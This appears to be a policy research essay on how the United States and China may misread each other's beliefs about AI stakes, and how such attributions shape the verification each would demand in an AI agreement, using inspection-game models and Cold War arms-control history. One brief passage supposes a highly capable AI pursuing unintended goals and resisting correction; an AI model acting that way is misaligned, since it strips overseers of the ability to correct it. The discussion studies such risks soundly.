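# How the United States and China misread each other's beliefs about what is at stake in AI

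## Mirror-imaging, beliefs about AI stakes, and why they matter for agreements

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and each government bases its AI policy partly on what it thinks the other believes about the technology. Many of these judgments concern AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. A government has reason to hurry if it expects such systems soon and expects the first country to build them to dominate the rest, but not if it sees AI as a useful industrial technology. A stakes belief is a government's belief about how soon powerful AI will come, how decisive it will be and how dangerous it is. An attribution is one state's view, right or wrong, of what another believes or intends.

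The United States and China may each be wrong about the other's aims in AI. Many American politicians and analysts believe China is racing to build AGI first, but they may be projecting their own view of the contest onto Beijing. Chinese officials may see American limits on chip sales as proof that the United States seeks permanent dominance. Either mistake would affect diplomacy, because a state that thinks its rival would give up almost anything to come first will expect cheating and ask for stricter checks before it signs a limit on AI. However, both beliefs may be partly right, or may have become right since 2024.

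### Mirror-imaging, hostile inference and worst-case assumptions

Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival sees the world, weighs costs and sets goals the same way as one's own side. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of essays first written for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) describes it as a way of filling gaps in knowledge. An analyst who does not know what a foreign government wants assumes it wants what the United States would want in its place. In 1977, for example, American intelligence agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many officials, especially those who knew the country least, judged its interests by American standards and dismissed the evidence because they thought South Africa had no enemy against whom a bomb would be useful.

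That mistake made a danger look smaller than it was, but mirror-imaging can also exaggerate a danger, depending on what the analyst already believes. Team B, a panel of outside experts who reviewed CIA estimates of the Soviet Union in 1976, accused the agency of projecting American moderation onto Soviet leaders. An American who thinks AI will settle the balance of power would err the other way and assume that Beijing is racing, whether or not it is. Heuer concedes that mirror-imaging may be the only method left to analysts who cannot find out how a foreign government thinks, but he advises them to put little confidence in the result.

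The political scientist Robert Jervis found the same fault in diplomatic history. One of the fourteen hypotheses in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis 1968) is that people find it hard to see that an issue vital to them may matter little to others, and that a rival may be "playing an entirely different game". Jervis quotes the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper on the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain, who could not believe that Hitler was fundamentally different from himself and so assumed that Hitler wanted peace too. But Jervis also reports an objection to explaining Chamberlain's views by his background, which is that the views of many other prominent Britons of the 1930s do not fit the pattern. Projection is easy to allege but hard to prove, since an American who says that China is racing may be projecting or may have evidence.

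Mirror-imaging is only one way to get a rival wrong. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) used "misperception" to cover inaccurate inferences, miscalculations of consequences and misjudgements of how others will react. People often confuse mirror-imaging with hostile inference, which starts from something the rival has done. When an act harms a state, Jervis argued, its leaders tend to conclude that harm was the purpose. Heuer explains that people usually infer goals from effects, and a government knows the effects on itself far better than it knows the bargaining that led another government to act. He adds that the hostile reading will often be correct. Because hostile inference requires no projection, a Chinese official can conclude that Washington wants permanent dominance without wanting it for China or believing in AGI.

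The same habit makes concessions less effective. An observer quoted by Heuer said that during the Egyptian-Israeli peace talks of 1978–79, Egyptians attributed their own willingness to sign to a love of peace and Israeli compromises to outside pressure, while Israelis believed that they themselves wanted peace and that Egypt was acting under pressure.

A planner can also act on a worst-case assumption without believing it. Jervis noted that officials often think they are playing safe when they treat a doubtful state as hostile, and that they may be right, given the harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is hostile, *U* the loss from an unnecessary arms build-up and *S* the loss from trusting a hostile state. Arming has the lower expected loss when (1 − *p*) × *U* is less than *p* × *S*. If misplaced trust would do twenty times as much harm as a needless build-up,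 the condition holds for any *p* above 1/21, or about 5%. A planner could think a rival 90% likely to be harmless and still have good reason to arm. But this calculation omits the rival's reaction. The rival sees the build-up and may arm in reply, so *p* may change. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened.

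In practice, mirror-imaging, hostile inference and worst-case assumptions can be distinguished by what would change the judgement. Mirror-imaging ought to weaken when analysts learn how the rival reasons, and hostile inference ought to weaken when the state that acted can show another motive. Evidence about motives hardly affects a worst-case assumption, because the planner never claimed to know them, but a change in the costs or a reliable means of early warning might. The American error at issue here is mainly mirror-imaging, because American analysts know little about what Chinese leaders privately expect from AI and have strong expectations of their own. The possible Chinese error is mainly hostile inference, because the American chip controls are public and do China real harm. Officials on both sides also plan for the worst out of prudence, which can make them sound surer of a rival's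 intentions than they are.

### Four questions inside a stakes belief

The statement that a government "believes in AGI" runs together at least four questions, and the answers need not go together.

*Is powerful AI near?* The answer depends a good deal on how AGI is defined. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a demanding definition, under which AGI must perform most cognitive tasks as well as the most competent humans. It cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put a 50% chance on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated timelines have shortened quickly since then. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived.

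*Does the first to reach it gain lasting dominance?* A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for a state to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep doing so. The case that AI could provide one rests largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly does the research that produces more capable AI. A lead of months might then grow into a gap no rival could close. Some analysts fear that the leader could neutralise an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missiles or by building a leak-proof missile defence. Rendall and colleagues also report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to hold up even against superintelligence, while others expect spies to make any lead short-lived. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, calls decisive advantage the dominant narrative in Washington but disputes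 it, arguing that AI development has no finish line and noting that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

*Would the winner use it against rivals?* Any answer is a judgement about the leading country's character and intentions, and Chinese suspicion of American chip policy is mostly about this question. Graylin argues that even the first country to reach superintelligence might lose the military benefit within weeks or months, unless it was ready to launch an all-out strike with untested systems.

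One worry is that people could lose control of a very capable AI system, which might pursue goals nobody meant to give it and resist correction. If that risk is serious, winning a race to build one may be no safer than losing it.

The second Trump administration seems to believe that AI could bring dominance, but not that people could lose control of it. Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration has made global dominance in AI an official aim. Rendall and colleagues, three critics of racing, say the administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent system would do what people want, though they infer this from what officials have not done.

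The answers also don't determine a policy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays argued for an American lead, took loss of control seriously but reached the opposite conclusion to Rendall and colleagues. He argued that a healthy lead would give the United States time to stop and make its systems safe. Evidence that Chinese leaders worry about losing control of AI therefore doesn't show whether they would slow down. Similarly, an observer who correctly concludes that they think AGI is near could still be wrong to assume they expect it to be decisive.

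### Whose beliefs, and how anyone could know them

Beliefs about AI itself are first-order beliefs. A second-order belief is what one state thinks the other believes about it, such as what American officials think Beijing believes about American aims. If American officials restricted chips for a narrow military reason and Chinese officials read the restriction as a plan to hold China back for good, the Chinese officials would be wrong about American motives. If the American officials also assumed that their reason was obvious to everyone, their second-order belief would be wrong too, and they might mistake a Chinese countermeasure for unprovoked aggression.

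Jervis thought this kind of mistake was common. Governments that do not hide their intentions, he argued, tend to assume that others see them accurately. In 1907 a British official's memorandum described Germany as a threat. Sanderson, a former head of the Foreign Office, replied that to a foreigner reading the British press, the Empire must look like a giant sprawled over the globe, with gouty fingers and toes that nobody could approach without making it scream. Jervis remarks that few of Sanderson's countrymen could believe that others saw them this way.

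"China" and "the United States" are each also shorthand for leaders, ministries, companies and scientists who disagree among themselves. Jervis found that outsiders regularly overestimate how unified a foreign government is, partly because they see its finished policies but not the disagreements behind them. Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience of business in China, describes Chinese AI as many companies competing for customers. By his account, neither government knew much about what the Chinese firm DeepSeek had achieved before its models became famous in January 2025. But he accepts that the Chinese state can still direct these firms when it thinks vital interests are at risk. American policy is not uniform either. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but the Trump administration later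 let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its powerful H200 chip to China under certain conditions.

Several kinds of evidence bear on what a government believes, but none is conclusive. Leaders can easily say things they don't believe, but ignoring their speeches is risky. In 1998 India tested nuclear weapons after its new government had campaigned on a promise to add them to the arsenal, which most American analysts, as Heuer recounts, had dismissed as campaign talk. Taking words at face value can also mislead. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China, which the Chinese government's text called an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" in its place, so a reader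 could easily mistake the American name for a statement about machines beyond human ability. The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text did not use it. Official plans can also be hard to interpret, because the Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

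Budgets and compute (the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that AI needs) are better evidence of what leaders believe, since they cost money. Graylin puts the Chinese build-out at a fraction of the American one. Chinese leaders may not expect a decisive race, or they may simply be unable to buy the chips. Their response when Washington allowed sales of H200 chips is clearer evidence. The Chinese government made its companies seek approval to buy them, and remarks by the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that none had sold. Leaders who thought the contest would be decided within months would probably have bought all they could, though the restriction might also reflect a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers for a long race.

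Rendall and colleagues doubt that an AI race has begun, partly because they do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But a well-hidden programme would look much the same from outside as no programme.

In a 1940 case that Jervis describes, the British and the Norwegians detected German ships moving north and assumed they were heading for the Atlantic, as expected, although the course suited an invasion of Norway equally well. Jervis recommends that analysts write down in advance what would count against their theory. More data is no substitute for doing this. In an experiment that Heuer describes, eight expert racing handicappers ranked the horses in 40 past races using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 facts about each horse. Their average accuracy stayed flat while their confidence rose steadily.

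### Chip controls, verification and what the two governments have signed

Export controls are American legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They matter because training the most capable AI systems takes very large numbers of these chips. The controls began as a narrow measure, under the slogan "small yard, high fence". By Graylin's account, they now cover the machines that print circuits, chip-design software, high-bandwidth memory, chemicals and some AI models. The H200 decision loosened the limits, but Washington tightened them again just before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

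Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. To verify a limit on AI development, inspectors would need to know where the large stocks of chips are and what they are being used for, since the same data centre can train a new model or serve customers with an old one. Giving inspectors that access can expose commercial and military secrets. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what a system can do are imprecise. They also expect that in the long run better algorithms will let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so counting advanced chips would then no longer be enough.

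As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no binding limit on AI development to verify. The September summit produced a channel for AI-related incidents and a plan for further talks, but no binding agreement (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen the two leaders went a little further and agreed on "minimum guardrails", and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. They also agreed that humans should stay in charge of military decisions made with AI, but neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Checking it would presumably mean looking inside command systems, which both militaries guard more closely than any data centre.

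## How an attributed belief changes the verification a state demands

Before a state signs a limit on AI, it has to decide what verification to demand: how likely the checks must be to catch cheating, how quickly they must do so and how much access inspectors must have. Arms controllers call verification adequate when it would expose significant cheating in time for the other side to respond. What counts as adequate depends partly on how tempting cheating would be, so a government's demand depends partly on what it thinks the other government believes about AI. There is no AI treaty in which to observe this link, so the case for it rests on simple models and the history of other weapons.

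### The rival's temptation to cheat

Suppose a state would gain *G* by secretly breaking an agreement and would lose *L* if inspectors caught it. If they catch it with probability *p*, its expected gain from cheating is (1 − *p*) × *G* and its expected loss is *p* × *L*. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once *p* reaches *G*/(*G* + *L*). Models of this kind, in which an inspector checks a party that may want to break its obligations, are called inspection games. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) traces how analysts have applied them to treaties.

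Suppose, for illustration, that China would lose 8 if it were caught secretly breaking a limit. If Chinese leaders see AI mainly as a useful industrial technology, breaking the limit undetected might be worth 2 to them, and a detection probability of 2/(2+8), or 0.2, would deter them. If the American government thinks they believe the race is decisive, it might put the gain at 32 and insist on a probability of 32/(32+8), or 0.8. The American estimate of what Chinese leaders believe therefore quadruples the detection probability the United States demands, even though China's laboratories and conduct are the same in both cases.

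Detection also has to come early enough to matter, since a state that had already won a decisive strategic advantage might be beyond punishment. *Timely inspection and deterrence* added a "critical time" to inspection games, which is the longest a violation can go unnoticed before it defeats the agreement's purpose. For AI, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, so inspectors have 12 months to find a secret advance. In Gan's example, advancing unnoticed is worth 3.2 to either country, a mutual pause 2.5 and an open race 1.0. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it escapes detection and loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it in time. By the formula, the chance of timely detection must exceed 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, to deter cheating.

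Gan assumed these payoffs rather than estimating them from evidence. They include 4 for strategic control and 1 for everything else a surviving country would keep. If an American analyst thought China valued control at 8, Gan's equations would put the required detection probability at 50%. That probability would stay below 70% however highly China valued control, because a country that values its share of control more also has more to lose from the risk of catastrophe in an open race. The simpler formula holds *L* fixed and lets the required probability rise towards certainty, so it probably exaggerates the effect of a very large attributed gain.

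A state that believes AI is dangerous has less reason to break a pause secretly. Gan assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe if one country races alone. If that chance were 34% and the other values stayed the same, a secret advance would be worth no more than a mutual pause, and inspectors would have nothing to deter. An analyst who believes Beijing sees AI as decisive, but overlooks any Chinese fear of losing control of it, will overestimate Beijing's temptation to cheat.

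Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. They reason that a system able to defeat a nuclear power would also endanger the country that built it, through preventive war, loss of control or a seizure of power at home. To illustrate, if mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back while the rival races 0, the state should hold back when it thinks the rival's restraint is more than 1/9 (about 11%) likely. Even verification that is far from perfect could provide that much confidence.

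Their argument assumes that both governments understand the danger and that each knows the other does. Another of their examples shows how much the second condition matters. In it, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build. If they thought China had only a 5% chance of building one, they would wait.

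How much each side values winning also matters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a calculation in which a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in an agreement. It assumes that they value winning about one and a half times as much as the existing balance of power, and that the first to defect has at most a 75% chance of winning. If a rival instead valued winning three times as much as the existing balance, and losing at zero, it would have to perceive a risk of about 56% before it preferred to stay in.

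### Suspicion and the value of a clean report

A government also has some view of how likely its rival is to cheat, and that view affects what it learns from an inspection. Imagine a monitoring system that catches 90% of cheating and raises a false alarm against an honest state 5% of the time. A government that began with a 5% suspicion of cheating receives a clean report. By Bayes' rule, the remaining chance is

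(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.6%.

If the government had started at 40%, perhaps because it thought the rival believed in a decisive race, the same clean report would leave it at

(0.40 × 0.10) / (0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6%.

To bring the more suspicious government down to the lower figure, the system would have to catch about 99.2% of cheating, missing roughly one violation in 125 instead of one in ten.

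An alarm widens the disagreement. The government that initially thought cheating was 5% likely would now think it about 49% likely and might ask for an explanation. The one that started at 40% would be about 92% sure and might leave the agreement, even though one in twenty inspections of an honest state sets off a false alarm.

Repeated inspections help, but usually less than they would if their results were independent. Two independent clean reports would lower the suspicious government's estimate from 40% to about 0.7%. But a state that had hidden a data centre from the first inspection would probably hide it from the next in the same way.

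Detection rates near 99% are hard to reach because a violator can choose where to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that a verification system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. Inspectors might catch 99% of forbidden work in declared data centres, but if they would find only half of the undeclared ones, a violator would build an undeclared one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis to show that outsiders can detect a hidden facility with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That analysis does not establish the smallest facility that outsiders could detect, and the paper gives little attention to deliberate concealment. Checks on the location of individual chips could narrow this gap, but they would raise new disputes.

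### How much access the inspected side will grant

If inspections never harmed the inspected state, misjudging a rival's beliefs would matter little, because an honest state could open every building to its rival. Coe and Vaynman (2019) proved a version of this in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, using a model in which one state may arm and another monitors it. If monitoring reveals nothing of military use beyond whether the state is arming, some imperfect level of monitoring will support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

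Inspections usually reveal more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. Monitoring must give enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. The minimum access needed rises when a state could arm faster in secret or when its new arms would shift the balance further. If that minimum exceeds the maximum, no agreement is possible.

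The model assumes that each state knows what the other stands to gain and lose. In practice each has to guess, and errors can affect both the minimum verification a state demands and the maximum it allows. An American government that wrongly thinks China expects a decisive race will set its minimum too high. Chinese officials who wrongly think the United States seeks permanent dominance will set their maximum too low, because they will expect American planners to use whatever the inspectors learn.

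Suppose China would grant enough access for a 0.5 probability of detecting cheating if it trusted America's purpose, but only enough for a 0.3 probability if it didn't. The true gain from cheating is still 2 and the loss is still 8.

| American estimate of China's gain from cheating | Detection demanded | China trusts the purpose (offers 0.5) | China does not (offers 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 0.2 | Agreement possible | Agreement possible, with less room |
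| 5.3 (moderate error) | 0.4 | Agreement possible | No agreement |
| 32 (large error) | 0.8 | No agreement | No agreement |

On these figures, Chinese suspicion alone doesn't prevent a deal, but a large American error does, even if China trusts the inspectors completely. For estimates between about 3.4 and 8, the two mistakes together prevent a deal that either alone would allow, so either government could rescue it by correcting its own mistake. The two mistakes differ in effect because of the numbers chosen. If distrust cut the Chinese offer to 0.1, Chinese suspicion alone would prevent a deal.

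A real treaty would also require American laboratories to accept checks on China's behalf. If the Chinese government thought Washington wanted permanent dominance, it would believe the United States had much to gain from cheating. It would then demand more access to American data centres and offer less access to its own.

Heavier punishment can deter cheating when the gain is larger, but it also makes each false alarm more harmful. If a cheat stood to lose 32 instead of 8, a detection probability of 0.5 would deter cheating even when the gain was 32. But Coe and Vaynman point out that false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complies may still be punished.

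Iraq in the 1990s shows how refusing access can reinforce a suspicion. By Coe and Vaynman's account, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, whose job was both to hide weapons work and to protect Saddam's life. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials still took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, though some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might fear for his regime. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons, almost entirely on presumption, because Iraq had successfully hidden programmes before. The suspicion had some basis, since Iraq planned to restart the work once sanctions ended. The parallel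 with AI is only partial, because the United States misread Iraq's reasons for refusing access, not its beliefs about a technology.

In the negotiations that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two sides narrowed their disagreement over inspections. The United States first proposed inspections anytime, anywhere. The Soviet Union refused, and American policymakers realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and industrial processes. They later asked for close inspection of a single Soviet production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The United States signed although its officials understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Considering how inspections would affect their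 own country seems to have led American policymakers to demand less.

### Whether inspectors could check AI without learning too much

A technology's physical nature also affects the floor and the ceiling, whatever governments believe about each other. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 kinds of military technology on two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much an inspector might learn beyond what the inspection is meant to check.

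Arms control can become easier when weapons are easier to tell apart from civilian technology. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze in 1964, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans asked to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and the Americans stopped asking for inspections. Satellites became harder to tell apart during the 1970s because they took on many military and commercial uses, and a spacecraft able to repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The two governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979 while their satellite talks were getting nowhere, so their beliefs about each other can't fully explain the different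 outcomes.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is separate from most other activity. States have accepted intrusive inspections of reactors and enrichment plants because the inspections reveal little about their other forces. A technology that is widely used and whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where inspectors need the most access and could do the most damage with it. They expect military AI to fall into this zone and suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI instead of what AI they possess.

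Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but not for superintelligence. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and states could keep its training clusters apart from military computing. They concede that the argument weakens if developers learn to spread training over many sites or use much less computing power. The separation also looks doubtful while military programmes can run on the same clusters as commercial work.

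*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run (the computing job that produces an AI model) above a set amount of computation on covered chips. An undeclared run above that threshold would be a violation. The agreement would be less demanding than a cap on capability, because both countries could continue to develop AI as long as they gave each other warning of what they were doing.

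Even this would require a good deal of access. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, describes some of the methods in its *Summary* of a technical report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. Inspectors could count chips, have data centres log their work and re-run a sample of it on hardware that both sides trust. The logs would be strong evidence, but re-running the work could expose code, training data or the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Inspectors could avoid this by watching power use and network traffic from outside, but a determined cheat could disguise those signs more easily. Daley adds that the records could reveal how fast a country can mobilise computing power and which facilities support its national security work.

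Daley argues that these problems feed one another:

1. The inspected government fears what its rival could infer from the data, so it restricts access.
2. With less access, the other side is less sure that it is complying.
3. Politicians and officials whose consent the treaty needs use the doubt to demand a higher standard of verification.
4. Inspectors need more access to meet that standard, and the inspected government's fear grows.

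Better analysis makes Daley's loop faster. AI that can spot a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records, including those stored before the software existed. An attributed belief has the most influence at the loop's third step. A senator convinced that Beijing expects a decisive race has a reason to call any remaining doubt intolerable. Similar disputes troubled the 1963 negotiations over how many inspections a nuclear test ban needed. Daley infers the loop from such history, and nobody has yet seen it operate in an AI negotiation.

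Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability, which means designing checks that separate the answer about compliance from all other information and let the inspected state confirm what information left the site. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks cryptography could eventually do this. One party would run agreed code on its private data and prove the result without showing the data. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have already demonstrated a version. But Harack warns that it might be foolhardy to trust existing hardware against a determined US or Chinese attempt to break in, and proposes an additional data centre that both sides would oversee. A more complete system would take a few years to build. It would allow more access without requiring either government to change its mind about the other, though officials who expect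 a bid for dominance may distrust the equipment too.

### Danger and verification in past treaties

If higher stakes led to stricter checks in any simple way, treaties on the most dangerous weapons should have the strongest verification. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tested this at Uppsala University with 31 arms control agreements. They scored each from 0 to 100 on six features:

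- how many checking mechanisms it has
- how much access inspectors get
- whether inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections start automatically
- what it says about national means of monitoring, such as satellites
- how much of a weapon's life cycle the checks cover

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access counted for most.

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more on average than those on low-risk ones. START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 58.69. But there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82, although few weapons could do more harm. The Open Skies treaty, under which countries let each other fly over their territory, scored 36.47, above the average for high-risk agreements. Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to politics. The United States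 and the Soviet Union could each demand strict checks of the other and had equal reason to do so, while treaties with many members tended to have weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons.

Their finding is evidence against the claim that danger alone produces strict verification. It is weaker evidence about attributed beliefs, because the danger of a weapon is different from the gain a state expects from hiding one. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a hidden weapon matters more when nobody else has any. The scores also measure what governments signed, not what they demanded. When a government demanded more access than the other side offered, the result was usually no treaty, or one with few checks. The Biological Weapons Convention could have a low score because its members demanded little or because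 they could not agree on inspections. Vaynman and Volpe's account of biotechnology, which they place in the dead zone, supports the second explanation. A better test would compare each government's negotiating demands with its private estimates of the other's intentions.

### Demands that come from a state's own beliefs

A government that itself thinks AI is decisive may insist on near-perfect verification even if it reads its rival's beliefs correctly, because it has so much to lose from a single failure.

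Suppose two governments will each tolerate an expected loss of 0.5. The first thinks a hidden breakout would mean a loss of 100 and correctly puts the chance of cheating at 5%. Its expected loss without checks is 5, so it needs inspectors to catch 90% of violations. The second thinks a breakout would mean a loss of only 10 but wrongly puts the chance of cheating at 40%. Its expected loss without checks is 4, so it needs inspectors to catch 87.5%. The two demands would look almost the same to an outsider, but better information about the rival would remove only the second. At a 5% chance of cheating, the second government's expected loss would be 0.5 without checks, so it would need none.

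Mirror-imaging could combine the two problems. An American official who thinks AI is decisive and assumes that Beijing agrees might put the loss at 100 and the chance at 40%, and would then demand 98.75%. If the official learned that the true chance was 5%, the demand would fall only to 90%. Correcting an attribution could therefore help but still leave the two governments far apart.

In Gan's model, too, monitoring can deter a breakout without making the leader safe from one. The 32% detection probability makes cheating unprofitable, but a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A leader that would tolerate only a 5% chance of success would need inspections to be nearly eight times as intensive, which is more than four times the highest level either country would accept in Gan's example. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it might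 expose.

At the extreme, a country that believes AI will be decisive may refuse any agreement. Daley points out that a leading country expecting a durable monopoly has no reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rivals. Such a government might still negotiate and ask for inspections it knew the other side would reject. A demand for very strict verification is therefore poor evidence of what a government thinks about its rival.

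*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties by assuming that signatories hold similar beliefs about AI's risks and benefits. Its reasons are that leading figures in AI from both countries have signed a statement on the risks, and that governments willing to negotiate would probably share their concern. That may be right, but two governments with the same beliefs can still misjudge what the other believes.

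A correct reading of a rival's beliefs can also go out of date. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. A treaty whose checks assumed China saw little to gain from cheating would then be too weak. The two countries' capabilities may change as well. In the game described by *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the temptation to cut corners and sprint is greatest when the two are closely matched. In Gan's model, the necessary checks grow even if neither side's beliefs or visible lead change, because both continue to add computing power during the pause. The time a secret programme needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. In the main example, the burden of adequate monitoring exceeds the agreement's value to either country after about 19 months. A state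 that asks for more verification than its rival's present beliefs justify may just be allowing for these changes.

Underestimating a rival is dangerous too. If cheating is worth 32 to China but the United States puts it at 2, American negotiators will accept a detection probability of 0.2. China could then expect to gain 0.8 × 32 − 0.2 × 8, or 24, by cheating. Iraq hid the extent of its nuclear programme from the United States before the 1991 Gulf War. It kept concealing information afterwards, and investigators learned of much of it only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Lowering an American estimate of Chinese ambitions would make an agreement easier to reach, but would make it safer only if the lower estimate were true. If China were racing, it would have good reason to offer the same verbal reassurances as if it were not, so American officials would want to see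 it take actions that a racing government would be unwilling to take.

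## The Cold War argument over what Soviet leaders believed

For much of the Cold War, American analysts disagreed about whether Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war. Some accused others of mirror-imaging, which meant assuming that Moscow shared American ideas. The disagreement mattered for arms control because a country that expects to win a war has more to gain from hiding weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed, some of its former officers and officials described what they had believed, and their testimony is a rough check on what the analysts claimed.

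### Team B and the charge of mirror-imaging

The CIA and the other American intelligence agencies regularly wrote a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. By the mid-1970s some of the president's outside advisers on intelligence thought these estimates were too complacent and wanted a group of sceptics to write a rival one. The former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that William Colby, the director of central intelligence, turned them down, but that his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

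The result was Team B, which had twelve weeks to do its work. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and its advisers included Paul Nitze, a veteran of American nuclear policy. Its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately picked people known for "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies held.

Team B began by arguing that satellites and listening posts gave the agencies' analysts a great deal of information about Soviet weapons but little about what Soviet leaders wanted them for. The analysts had to assume some purpose to interpret the data, and Team B thought they had assumed an American one without noticing. Most Americans saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so they thought a nuclear arsenal was useful only as a threat. The analysts therefore supposed that Soviet leaders wanted enough missiles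 to deter an attack and would slow their buildup once they had them. Team B traced this outlook to American history. It argued that a commercial country protected by oceans could treat war as an aberration, but that Russia had fought along its land borders for centuries, and its rulers used military force alongside every other means of persuasion and coercion.

Team B concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority in every branch of the armed forces and seemed to have decided that "nuclear war could be fought and won". It believed they treated arms talks as another way to compete with the United States. It also warned that the Soviet threat might peak between 1980 and 1983.

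Even if American analysts had no good grounds for thinking that Soviet leaders shared their view of nuclear war, it did not follow that Soviet leaders held the opposite view. Team B needed separate evidence for that, and relied mainly on Soviet military writings and the size of the build-up. The same problem can arise in arguments about AI, since a critic who shows that Americans are projecting their idea of a race onto China has not shown that China isn't racing.

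Pipes made the case to the public in July 1977 in a magazine article, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War". The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that he told a dinner at Harvard that October that the Soviet Union would be ahead in almost all aspects of nuclear arms development by 1981 or 1982. Another article in The Harvard Crimson traced the supposed Soviet belief that it could fight and win a nuclear war to high-level committees of the 1950s. The writer said these committees had decided by 1959 that nuclear missiles were the decisive weapons of modern war, but conceded that outsiders knew little about the discussions.

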